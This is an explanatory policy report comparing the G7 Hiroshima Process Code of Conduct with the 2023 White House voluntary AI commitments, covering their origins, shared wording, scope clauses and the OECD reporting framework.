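# The G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct and the 2023 White House Voluntary AI Commitments Compared

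## What are the two documents, and did one grow out of the other?

The White House voluntary AI commitments are eight promises on safety, security and public trust that AI companies made to the Biden administration in 2023. The Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct is a list of eleven recommended actions for developers of advanced AI, which the Group of Seven (G7) published on 30 October 2023. The G7 is a forum for Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part in its summits. Neither document is legally binding. American officials have described the Code as an expanded, international version of the commitments, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, has given an account of the Code's origins that does not include them.

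### The White House commitments

President Biden announced the commitments on 21 July 2023. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, is a few pages long and does not name the companies. The White House fact sheet released with the announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, names the first seven. A second fact sheet, released with the September announcement, names the eight that joined then. One more company joined in 2024.

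- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI
- September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI
- July 2024: Apple

The July signatories were all US companies, as the Associated Press called them in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023). The September group included Cohere, headquartered in Toronto, and Stability AI, headquartered in London, so the common description of the signatories as US companies is not quite right for that group. The U.S. State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (May 2024) also undercounts the foreign-based companies, mentioning only one among the eight.

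The commitments fall under three headings. Under safety, the companies promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to red-team their models, which means deliberately trying to make them fail or do harm. A red team might try to get a model to help design a weapon or break into a computer network. The companies agreed to use both their own staff and outside experts for this work.

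Under security, the companies promised to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so the promise covers threats from a company's own employees as well as from hackers. The companies also agreed to reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.

The remaining four commitments concern trust. In one, the companies agreed to develop watermarks, provenance data or both for AI-made images, video and sound. A watermark is a signal embedded in the content so that software can recognise it later. Provenance data is attached to the content and records which service or model made it. The other three are to publish reports on what models can and cannot do, to prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and to build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

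The companies meant the White House commitments to last only until binding rules on much the same subjects took effect, and the administration called the commitments a first step towards such rules.

### The Code

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is longer, at eight pages. Unlike the White House commitments, it was written by governments, which addressed it to any organisation that develops the most advanced systems, including universities and public bodies as well as companies. "Advanced" covers generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, and foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build many applications. The Code opens with a preamble on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, then sets out the eleven actions, each with a heading and some paragraphs of explanation. The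 actions run from testing before release to the handling of personal data.

The wording of the two documents reflects their different authorship. Companies "commit" to actions in the White House text, whereas the Code mostly uses "should" or "are encouraged to" for organisations. The G7 governments described the Code as voluntary guidance to follow while they developed more lasting rules, and as a living document that they would review and update. In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders welcomed the Code and called on developers to commit to applying it, but did not list any companies that had done so.

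The Code is also one of four parts of a framework that G7 ministers endorsed in December 2023. The other three are a background report on generative AI, a set of guiding principles, and joint projects on matters such as labelling AI-made content (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*). The Code turns eleven of the twelve guiding principles into more specific instructions for developers. The White House commitments are not part of a comparable framework.

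### From Luleå to the G7

The idea of an international code is older than the White House commitments. G7 leaders set up the Hiroshima AI Process, their joint work on generative AI, at a summit in Japan on 19 May 2023. Twelve days later, American and European ministers met in Luleå, Sweden, for the Trade and Technology Council, which coordinates policy between the two sides. Margrethe Vestager, who ran digital and competition policy at the European Commission, announced there that the EU and the US would draft a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies.

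*Fourth EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council Ministerial Stakeholder Event Report* (Ford, 2023) records the reasoning that the technology was moving quickly, legislation would take time, and voluntary standards could guide companies in the meantime. Vestager wanted other countries to join and mentioned India and Indonesia. Gina Raimondo, the US Secretary of Commerce, said the Council's work would eventually feed into the G7. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Brad Smith, president of Microsoft, sat on the same panel, and both their companies were among the July signatories.

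The law firm Covington (2023) described the plan in more detail. The EU and the US would give G7 leaders a joint proposal for non-binding standards on risk audits, transparency and other matters, which companies could then sign. Vestager thought a draft could be ready within weeks, according to Reuters' *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (2023). In Newsday's *US, Europe working on voluntary AI code of conduct*, Antony Blinken, the US Secretary of State, spoke more vaguely of "voluntary codes of conduct", in the plural, open to all like-minded countries.

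Senior U.S. and EU officials talked publicly about a joint code, but the communiqué from Luleå, the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023), does not mention one. The two sides agreed there to give generative AI special emphasis in their existing work on measuring AI risks, and added that this would complement the Hiroshima AI Process. The July commitments and the G7's published statements that autumn do not mention a transatlantic draft either. If one existed, its influence on the Code is hard to judge.

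Washington did produce the set of company promises, seven weeks after Luleå. In its introduction, the administration said that it would work with allies and partners on "a strong international code of conduct" for AI. Blinken and Raimondo were more specific the following week in *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly*, writing that the US would continue to work through the Japan-led process "to expand and internationalise these commitments". They added that G7 action could inform a code of conduct for private actors and governments, along with common regulatory principles for states. The article is probably the best single piece of evidence for the American account, because the two secretaries stated the intention three months before there was a Code to take credit for.

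The administration had also consulted other governments about the commitments. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* reported in July that these included Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, and the September White House fact sheet lists all twenty. They are the other six G7 countries and fourteen from outside the G7: Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Kenya, Nigeria, Israel, the UAE, the Netherlands, India, Singapore, South Korea, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand. The EU as an institution is not on the list, although three of its largest members are.

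This list may mean that G7 partners had seen the American text early and had time to get used to it. It may also mean that some of them helped to shape it, which would make the commitments a little less American than they looked. The fact sheet gives no details of what any government asked for. In September, the administration described the commitments modestly, saying that they "complement" Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima AI Process.

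On 7 September 2023 the G7 digital and technology ministers published ten possible principles for developers of advanced AI, which were to form the basis of a code. Eight of the ten match the eight White House commitments roughly one for one. The other two concern risk management policies and technical standards. The ministers also said they would keep considering intellectual property and data protection.

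In October, Bloomberg's *G-7 plans to ask AI companies to agree to watermarks, audits* (Deutsch and Nardelli, 2023) described a later draft with eleven guidelines, one of which now dealt with intellectual property and personal data. The article also reported that the US had been pushing the other G7 countries to adopt the July commitments, and that the governments disagreed over whether anyone should monitor the companies.

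On 30 October, the day the Code came out, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long set of instructions on AI to federal agencies, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In section 11, Biden told the Secretary of State to lead efforts towards a strong international framework for AI, partly by encouraging allies to support "voluntary commitments similar to those that United States companies have made". The Secretary was also to develop common regulatory principles for foreign nations, much as Blinken and Raimondo had proposed in July. Section 11 does not mention the G7 or the Code. It is good evidence that spreading the commitments abroad was official policy, but weaker evidence that the Code resulted from that policy, because Biden described the task as still to be done.

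### Rival accounts of the Code's origin

After the Code was published, American officials were less reserved about its link to the voluntary commitments. Fick (2023), the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, told the Senate in written testimony on 15 November that the Code "draws heavily from the voluntary commitments". The U.S. State Department went further in its May 2024 strategy. It wrote that the United States had "internationalized and expanded on the voluntary commitments" through the G7, and was now trying to win acceptance for the Code among countries and companies outside the group.

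At least one signatory, Inflection AI, agreed. It wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the Code builds on existing commitments, "like those made at the White House in July", and extends them beyond the US. Inflection is a useful source because it knew the commitments firsthand. But it also had an interest in seeing the two as one set of rules, because a company that already follows the commitments would then have less to do under the Code.

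The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) gives a different account. It begins with the Commission's own announcement at Luleå on 31 May, after which the Commission worked with its G7 partners on the principles and the Code. The Commission presented both as an international complement to the AI Act, the binding EU law on AI that was then in its last stage of negotiation. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that both reflected EU values. Neither this account nor the Code mentions the White House commitments. In the Code, the only earlier AI text that the G7 governments claimed to build on is the set of AI principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies.

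These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The Commission's is mainly about who proposed an international code and who took part in negotiating it. It has a reasonable case, since Vestager announced the plan seven weeks before the White House had any commitments to promote abroad. The American account is about where the content came from, and the drafting record mostly supports it. The US had a finished list in July and said it would take it to the G7. In September the G7 published a draft covering the same eight subjects, and in October Bloomberg reported that the US was still pressing its partners to adopt the original. The Code's wording also contains a small leftover. Its first action includes the phrase "Organizations making these commitments", which is odd in a guidance document that nobody had yet signed and closely resembles "Companies making this commitment" in the White House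 text.

Common sources would explain why both documents deal with safety, transparency and fairness. Governments and companies had been publishing AI principles for years, and Habuka and Socol de la Osa conclude that the Code builds on existing policies across the G7 members. Common sources are a less convincing explanation for the particular selection of measures, which includes rewards for finding flaws, protection of model weights and watermarks. The 2019 OECD principles contain general values and recommendations to governments. Getting from those to such specific measures would take an intermediate text, and the White House commitments are the obvious candidate.

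Still, much of the work behind this expansion was not American, or not only American. Japan held the G7 presidency and ran the process. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023), described the September statement as the interim result of working groups that had been discussing generative AI since May, so the G7 was not simply waiting for a text from Washington. The EU pushed early for a code and argued for checking compliance. It may also have influenced the Code's language on human rights and privacy, but other members shared those concerns, and the published documents do not show which government proposed which action.

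The OECD's contribution to the Code is easier to trace. In July and August 2023 its staff compiled a report on generative AI, using input from the G7 working group, and the G7 ministers took their list of priority risks from it. That list included intellectual property, privacy and the protection of personal data. The White House text contains a general promise to protect privacy but nothing on copyright. The ministers' September draft left both subjects open, and the final Code covers them in its eleventh action.

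## What do both texts ask for, and what does the Code add?

All eight White House commitments have a counterpart in the Code, and in several places the wording is almost the same. The G7 governments widened most of the eight, weakened some, and added three actions, on risk management policies, technical standards and data. They also included the phrase "human rights", which does not appear in the White House text.

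| White House commitment | Action in the Code | Main change in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models, internally and externally | 1. Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks | Longer risk list; red-teaming is one example of testing |
| 2. Share information on risks with companies and governments | 4. Share information and report incidents | Adds incidents, evaluation reports and the public |
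| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | 6. Invest in security controls | Adds algorithms, servers, datasets and physical security |
| 4. Reward outsiders who find flaws | 2. Deal with flaws and misuse after release | Adds monitoring; rewards become optional |
| 5. Watermarks or provenance data for audio and visual content | 7. Content authentication and provenance | Covers all content, "where technically feasible" |
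| 6. Report capabilities and limitations | 3. Report capabilities and limitations | Adds risks to human rights |
| 7. Research societal risks | 8. Research societal, safety and security risks | Adds democratic values and environmental effects |
| 8. Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 9. Use AI on the world's greatest challenges | Adds the UN's development goals |
| None (1 and 2 touch on it) | 5. Governance and risk management policies | New action |
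| None (2 and 5 touch on it) | 10. International technical standards | New action |
| None (7 touches on privacy) | 11. Data quality, personal data and intellectual property | New action |

Habuka and Socol de la Osa found the same eight pairs in an annex that compares the Code with one document each from Canada, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US. Their annex differs from the table in the last three rows, where it ties actions 5 and 10 to commitment 2 and leaves only action 11 without an American counterpart. The link to action 10 is reasonable, because in commitment 2 the companies promised to join a forum for developing shared standards. The link to action 5 is weaker. Commitment 2 mentions the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, as an example of a shared standard, but the companies did not promise there to write or publish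 their own risk policies.

The annex also contains some evidence about where individual actions came from. Habuka and Socol de la Osa found no counterpart to action 9, on the world's greatest challenges, in the Canadian or British documents, and the EU articles they list for it are only loosely related. Action 11 has a counterpart everywhere except in the US. This is consistent with the US having supplied action 9 and other governments action 11, though a table of similarities can't prove it.

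### Shared wording

The Code does not cite the White House commitments, so the claim that one descends from the other is an inference from their wording, though a strong one. Both texts list risks that developers should test for, and the entries on cyber risks differ by two words. The G7 added "offensive" before "cyber capabilities" and changed "aid" to "enable". The rest of the entry is identical, including an aside that "such capabilities could also have useful defensive applications".

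In similarly close wording, both texts ask developers to establish "a robust insider threat detection program" that matches the protection of "their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". On labelling, both ask for provenance data to include "an identifier of the service or model that created the content" and let developers leave out information about the user.

Elsewhere the G7 governments seem to have edited American sentences for an international readership. Where the White House text has companies helping "citizens" understand AI, the Code has "individuals and communities". "Society's greatest challenges" became "the world's greatest challenges". Common sources explain this similar wording even less convincingly than they explain the choice of measures, because they would have to contain the same sentences.

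Part of this language later reached EU law. The European Commission's *Recital 110* is an online copy of one of the explanatory paragraphs in the AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024. It repeats most of the Code's risk list almost word for word and credits "international approaches". The White House text refers to weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use", and both the Code and the recital omit the comma after "design". The Act evidently borrowed this language from the Code, although the Commission had presented the Code as a complement to the Act. Some of the borrowed wording was first written for American companies.

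### Testing

In commitment 1, the companies promised to red-team every major new release the commitments cover and to give significant attention to five kinds of risk. The G7 kept all five in the same order, extended most and added two more.

| Risk | White House list | Added in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological | Nuclear risks; non-state actors |
| Cyber | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Nothing of substance |
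| Tool use | Control of physical systems | Interference with critical infrastructure; wider risks to health and safety |
| Self-replication | Models that copy themselves | Models that train other models |
| Society | Bias and discrimination | Breaches of law, including on privacy and data protection |
| Democracy and human rights | Not listed | Disinformation; harm to privacy |
| Chain reactions | Not listed | An event whose effects spread to a whole city, field of activity or community |

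Some of these additions are easier to act on than others. A red team can check whether a model helps with nuclear weapons much as it does for biological weapons. The chain-reaction entry describes how bad an event might be, but the G7 did not explain what kind of event it had in mind or how a developer would test for it. The Code also leaves out one American theme, national security, and never uses the phrase. The White House text gives national security as a reason for red-teaming, and Habuka and Socol de la Osa list this as a distinctive feature of the American document.

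The Code makes larger changes to when developers test and what they do afterwards. Commitment 1 applies to major public releases, while under action 1 organisations should test in secure environments at several points in a system's life, particularly before release. They should also keep technical documentation up to date and try to make datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that someone can later work out how a problem arose.

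Under the Code, companies should then mitigate the risks they find. Commitment 1 of the White House text contains no such promise. The White House said in its introduction that companies have a duty to make products safe before releasing them, but in the commitment, companies promised to look for dangers, support research and disclose their procedures. A company could do all of that and still release the model unchanged.

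The Code is weaker on red-teaming itself. The companies committed to internal and external red-teaming, whereas the G7 asked for a combination of internal and independent external testing, "such as red-teaming", so an organisation could follow action 1 using other methods. The G7 probably expected most developers to red-team anyway, since under action 3 they should publish the results.

### Security

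Commitment 3 protects only the weights of unreleased models. Companies promised to limit access to staff who need it for their jobs and to keep the weights in a secure environment. The G7 extended this to algorithms, servers and datasets, and to physical as well as digital access. The extension is sensible because a thief who had a developer's training data and algorithms might build a similar model without the weights, with enough computing power.

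The Code also includes measures that are routine in corporate security but absent from commitment 3, such as an assessment of cybersecurity risks, a process for managing vulnerabilities and regular reviews. Its wording varies in firmness, since organisations "should" have measures for storing weights securely, whereas security controls "may include" protection for algorithms, servers and datasets.

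That storage clause covers the weights of advanced AI systems in general, not only unreleased ones. Read strictly, it would be awkward for a company like Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models. But the G7 said the purpose was to prevent unauthorised access and "unsanctioned release", and a company that publishes its own weights has presumably sanctioned the release. So the Code probably does not discourage open models, although its wording could be clearer.

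### Labelling AI-made content

Commitment 5 of the White House text covers only audio and visual content. It excludes content that people can easily tell from reality and content designed to be recognisable as AI-made, such as the default voices of AI assistants. The G7 Code drops these exceptions and refers simply to "content", which would include text.

This is a big extension on paper, but it may change little in practice because watermarks are harder to make reliable in text than in images. A short passage has little room for a hidden signal, and paraphrasing can remove it. Both the heading and the explanation of action 7 limit it to what is "technically feasible", and a chatbot developer could reasonably rely on that limit.

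The promise on detection tools is also somewhat weaker in the Code. Under the White House text, companies "will also develop" tools to determine whether their system made a particular piece of content, while under the Code, organisations "should also endeavor to develop" them. The Code adds encouragement for organisations to use labels or disclaimers so that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. This is useful for text because a chatbot can carry a label even if nobody can reliably watermark its answers.

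### Information sharing and public reports

Commitment 2 covers sharing information about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The companies promised to set up or join a forum for this and to work closely with governments, civil society and academia. Action 4 has the same core and also uses the phrase "establish or join". The G7 added evaluation reports and incidents, meaning things that have gone wrong, to the information to be shared.

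Both texts involve governments, but the Code asks organisations to share this information directly with "relevant public authorities, as appropriate", while the White House text has a more general promise to engage with governments. The Code also asks organisations to report relevant information to the public while safeguarding intellectual property. It omits the White House text's mentions of the U.S. government and the NIST framework, as one would expect in a text that six other countries and the EU had to accept.

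The two texts ask for very similar public reports. Both call for a report with each significant new release, covering safety evaluations, limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. The G7 added evaluations of risks to human rights, and asked organisations to keep reports up to date and clear enough for users to understand. It left out an American proviso that lets companies withhold evaluations of dangerous capabilities where publishing them would be irresponsible. The omission may not mean much, because the G7 presented its list of report contents as examples.

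*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) took 100 specific facts that a developer could disclose about a model and checked which ones six government policies call for. The Code calls for 12 and the White House commitments for 7. Nearly all of the gap is in facts about how people use a model after release, where the Code calls for five and the commitments for one. Neither calls for any of the facts about what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. The EU AI Act, by comparison, calls for 30 of the 100.

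These counts are approximate, because one person coded each policy and matching a broad clause to a narrow fact takes judgement. Still, they suggest that the Code is only modestly more demanding about disclosure than the White House commitments, and that both voluntary texts are far less demanding than binding law.

### Weaker wording in the Code and in the September commitments

The Code most clearly weakens the White House commitments on rewards for finding flaws. In commitment 4, the companies committed to setting up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes", or to including AI in their existing bug bounty programmes. Action 2 of the Code uses the same phrase, but organisations are only "encouraged to consider, for example," using such means to help outsiders find and report flaws, so an organisation that considered a bounty programme and decided against it would still have done what the G7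 asked.

Under action 2, however, organisations should also monitor their systems after release for vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse, and act on what they find. The White House commitments include no general promise of this kind. For a system with millions of users, steady monitoring may well matter more than prizes for outsiders who report flaws, so it would be wrong to call action 2 weaker overall.

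On safety research, the Code's wording is at least as strong as that of the White House commitments. In action 8 of the Code, organisations "commit" to conducting and investing in safety research and to investing in tools that reduce risks. In commitment 7 of the White House text, companies "commit generally" to advancing such research.

The White House text had itself become a little softer before the Code came out. When eight more companies joined in September 2023, the administration issued a revised version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. Besides changing which models the commitments cover, it made four edits:

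- The introduction now refers to "generative AI (foundation) model technology" instead of AI technology in general.
- A new sentence recognises that different companies have different responsibilities, and that priorities depend on what each system can do.
- Companies red-team and share information "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations".
- The list of risks applies "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

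Commitments 3 to 8 did not change. The edits probably suited the new signatories, whose businesses were more varied than those of the first seven. Adobe, for example, makes image generators, which there is little point in testing for self-replication. The last edit resembles the Code, in which organisations attend to the listed risks "as appropriate". But the passages that closely match the Code are the same in both American versions, so they do not show which version the G7's negotiators worked from.

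### The three added actions

Under action 5, organisations should write, carry out and disclose risk management policies, including privacy policies that cover personal data, users' prompts and the system's outputs. They should also train staff in their duties. The nearest American equivalent is a promise in commitment 1 to disclose "red-teaming and safety procedures". A company could keep that promise by describing its tests, without explaining who is responsible for a risk or how it decides whether to accept one.

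Sanchez-Graells (2023) argued in *G7 Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct on Artificial Intelligence* that actions 1 and 5 are both about risk management and belong together, with action 5 making the work under action 1 visible to outsiders. The two actions do overlap, but action 5 still adds something, because outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its policy only if they have seen the policy.

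Action 10 encourages organisations to help develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, to use them. Sanchez-Graells thought that it asked for something organisations were already willing to do, and that its one meaningful detail, on distinguishing AI-made content from other content, added little to action 7. The White House text supports his point, because in commitment 5 the companies had already pledged to work with standards bodies on that problem. Action 10 also mentions standards for testing, cybersecurity and public reporting, so it is somewhat broader than he suggested. Even so, probably no large developer would need to change its behaviour to comply.

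Action 11, the most substantial of the three, concerns the data that goes into a model, which the White House commitments barely cover. The G7 encouraged organisations to manage the quality of training data to reduce harmful bias, and to respect privacy and intellectual property, "including copyright-protected content". It also suggested privacy-preserving training methods and tests to ensure systems do not reveal confidential data.

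In the White House text, "intellectual property" refers only to the companies' own property, since they promised to guard unreleased weights as "core intellectual property". In action 11 of the Code, the term also covers the property of writers, artists and others whose work may end up in training data. The White House text includes privacy in commitment 7 as a research topic and a general aim, but doesn't cover how to handle personal data in training.

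The wording of action 11 is mild, given that many countries already have laws on the subject. Organisations are "encouraged" to take each of the main measures, and the statement that they should also comply with the law appears only in the last line. Sanchez-Graells called that line an "apparent after thought" and argued that legal compliance should have been the starting point. His criticism seems fair, because a reader of action 11 could conclude that compliance is optional, when a developer in the EU must follow data protection law.

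### Human rights and unacceptable systems

The Code's preamble has no parallel in the White House text. In it, the G7 asked organisations to respect human rights, the rule of law, due process, diversity, fairness and democracy when they design, develop and deploy advanced AI. It also reminded states of their duties under international human rights law, and said companies should act in line with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises. The Code's actions on testing, public reports and research also refer to human rights. The White House text covers some of the same concerns, such as discrimination, privacy and the protection of children, but treats them as risks to society rather than as rights.

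The Code's preamble also contains the closest thing to a prohibition in either document. It says organisations should not build or release systems in ways that undermine democratic values, help terrorists or criminals, are especially harmful to people or communities, or create substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. The G7 described such uses as "not acceptable". The White House commitments do not name any system that companies promise not to build.

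The G7 did not define a substantial risk or say who decides when a system poses one, so it is unclear how much the clause rules out. The EU AI Act bans specific practices, including social scoring and some kinds of predictive policing. A developer can check a product against that list more easily than against a phrase like "undermine democratic values".

Scholars have mostly found the rights language thin. Sanchez-Graells thought it went little further than existing commitments, if at all. Habuka and Socol de la Osa were more positive and saw the Code as promoting these values, but they too wanted concrete steps, such as safeguards for freedom of expression and a right to a remedy for people harmed by AI decisions. *The Gender Code* (2025) points out that the Code never mentions gender and does not explicitly call for diversity within development teams, although its general provisions on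 risk could extend to gender-related harms. The White House commitments do not mention gender either.

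## Whom does each reach, and does anyone check compliance?

The White House commitments apply only to the 16 companies that made them. The Code is addressed to any organisation that develops advanced AI, in any country, but no company had signed it when the G7 published it. No inspector checks compliance with either document, though the Code has a public reporting scheme, which the OECD has run since February 2025. Seven of the 16 companies that made the White House commitments have used it.

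### Which models are in scope

Where the White House commitments mention particular models, a scope clause limits them to models above a certain level of capability, which the administration changed between July and September 2023.

The July commitments cover generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" (quoted in Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). They list GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of released models that a new one would have to beat. In September the White House changed the threshold to the company's own "current most advanced model".

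Suppose overall ability could be measured on a single scale, and that in September 2023 GPT-4 scored 100 and Cohere's best model scored 70. If Cohere then released a model that scored 80, the September clause would cover it because it beats Cohere's previous best, but the July clause would not, because it is still weaker than GPT-4. The change made sense for the companies that joined in September, since under the July wording a company some way behind the leaders could have signed and then gone years without releasing a model that the main promises covered.

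The September clause also has a gap. It compares a new model with the best one the company has "produced", whereas the July examples are all released models. A leading developer could keep a model that scores 130 for internal use and release a cheaper one that scores 110, which still beats everything on the market. The July clause would cover the release, but the September clause would not. The red-teaming promise would not cover the internal model either, since that promise applies to public releases. The wording allows this, though the administration presumably did not intend it.

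The July version also leaves unclear whether its frontier is fixed. If "current" refers to July 2023, the threshold stays at GPT-4 and its rivals, and nearly every major model since then is in scope. If it refers to the date of each release, the threshold rises with the industry, and a company that is always second never has a model in scope. The named models suggest a fixed threshold, which also fits the purpose better, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is no safer when a rival's model is stronger. But the word "frontier" suggests a moving one. Neither version defines "overall more powerful", and a small model trained only on biology could be dangerous yet fall outside both.

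The Code has no such threshold. The G7 addressed it to developers of "the most advanced AI systems" without naming any models or setting a test. *The Illusion of International Consensus* (Schildkraut and Millar, 2023), by two lawyers at Arnold & Porter, interprets this as excluding both developers of less advanced systems and businesses that only use AI systems. Developers whose systems are borderline have to decide for themselves whether the Code is meant for them.

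### How far the Code has spread

Japan has sought wider support for the Code among governments, mainly through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which it launched in May 2024. The group had 49 countries and regions at its launch, according to Newsday. By March 2026 it had 66, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and a linked Partners' Community had 38 companies and other organisations. The White House commitments never had an equivalent group, although the administration consulted 20 governments about them.

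Joining the Friends Group does not oblige a country's companies to do anything. The ministry says members support "the spirit" of the process, and the group's action plan for 2026 consists of voluntary initiatives. The number of organisations that report on their own conduct is a better measure of the Code's reach. An organisation comes closest to signing the Code by committing to it and completing the OECD's questionnaire, after which the OECD displays the organisation's name and logo.

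By the end of November 2026, the OECD's public list contained 60 reports from 44 organisations in 11 countries.

| Country | Organisations that have reported | White House signatories among them |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 11 | None |
| France | 10 | None |
| United States | 9 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce |
| Canada | 5 | Cohere |
| Germany | 2 | None |
| South Korea | 2 | None |
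| Denmark, India, Israel, Luxembourg, Romania | 1 each | None |

Of the 44 organisations, 37 are in G7 countries, so the Code has spread much further among governments than among developers. No organisation in Britain or Italy has submitted a report. French organisations submitted none in 2025 and ten in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of a new version of the questionnaire. Encouragement from the French government probably explains much of the increase.

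No Chinese organisation is on the list. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the first round of reporting under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), an organisation could report only if its home country belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so a developer there can follow the Code but could not report in that round.

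The figure of 44 also overstates how many developers of advanced AI take part. The list includes a preparatory school in Korea and the operator of the Paris metro. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, marked several sections of its report as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

Nine signatories of the White House commitments have not filed a report: Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI. Some have supported the process in other ways. Adobe and IBM are in the Partners' Community, according to the *Hiroshima AI Process* page of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group. Inflection publicly welcomed the Code in 2023. Meta's absence is probably the most important, because so many other developers build on its models.

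When the new version came out in May 2026, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had promised to report under it, but six months later fewer than half had done so. Those that had not included Mistral AI, the French developer, and Amazon, whose only report dates from October 2025.

### The dispute over monitoring

The G7 governments were still divided over monitoring a few weeks before the Code came out. Deutsch and Nardelli reported that the US opposed any oversight, while the EU wanted a mechanism to check compliance and publicly name companies that broke the Code. Their sources were anonymous, but the final text reads like a compromise between those positions.

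In the Code's preamble, the G7 governments committed to "develop proposals" for monitoring tools, in consultation with the OECD and others, to help organisations "stay accountable". They did not promise to adopt those proposals. They also encouraged organisations to support monitoring mechanisms that the governments "may explore to develop". They did not mention naming violators or specify who would do the monitoring.

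Italy made monitoring the Code's use a priority when it took over the G7 presidency in 2024. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) records that the G7 asked the OECD to develop ways to monitor how organisations that chose to adopt the Code were applying it. Twenty organisations in ten countries tested a draft questionnaire that summer, and the G7 agreed on the final version in December.

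Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has since described the resulting mechanism, in its *News & Updates*, as a means of "checking the status of compliance" with the Code. The OECD, which runs the mechanism, states that it does not review or verify what organisations submit, and that a listing does not certify compliance. The OECD's description is more accurate. The EU got a public list, but it covers only organisations that volunteered, and the US position largely prevailed on everything else.

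### The OECD reporting framework

The first version of the OECD reporting framework had 39 questions under seven themes, which cover the Code's eleven actions. Organisations explained how they identify and test for risks, protect their systems, report to the public, govern themselves internally, label AI-made content, invest in safety research and contribute to wider human interests. Their answers could be any length, and the OECD published them in full.

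The OECD's checks are administrative. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff confirm that the reporting organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. The reporting organisation attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and it should report again at least once a year.

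The pilot rules contain one possible sanction. The OECD may remove an organisation from its display page if the organisation's report turns out to be untrue, or if it "acted in a manner that is not in line" with that report. This is the closest either scheme comes to the EU's original idea. Since OECD staff do not check the substance of reports, they would depend on journalists, researchers or competitors to alert them to a false one.

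Twenty-five reports appeared in 2025. The OECD's own analysis of the first 20, Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, was fairly positive. Its main finding was that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, according to *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, a copy of the OECD summary published by the chamber of commerce EACCNY.

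Bogen and colleagues, from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, were less impressed after reading 24 of the reports, surveying 110 people in the field and interviewing some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one described mainly a specific model and ten mixed the two, which made the reports hard to compare. Most answers were general and hard to verify. Organisations often failed to distinguish current practices from plans, and they described red-teaming programmes without giving results such as error rates.

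The questions were part of the problem, because many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which invited a general yes. But the researchers also found that some large developers, which had the most capacity to answer in detail, gave short answers and links to their own policy documents. Companies can later change the linked pages, which makes the links a poor substitute for answers.

The OECD released version 2.0 of its reporting framework on 28 May 2026. It combines tick-box answers with written descriptions, separates model developers from companies that build on or use their models, and adds questions about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 reports between June and September 2026, and four more followed in November.

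The new format makes it possible to count practices. OECD's *Governing agentic AI* finds that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents, and 20 of those 26 report specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessments that look beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. These counts help show where practice is thin, but they rely on what organisations chose to report about themselves, and checkbox answers are no easier to verify than written ones.

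### How well the signatories kept their promises

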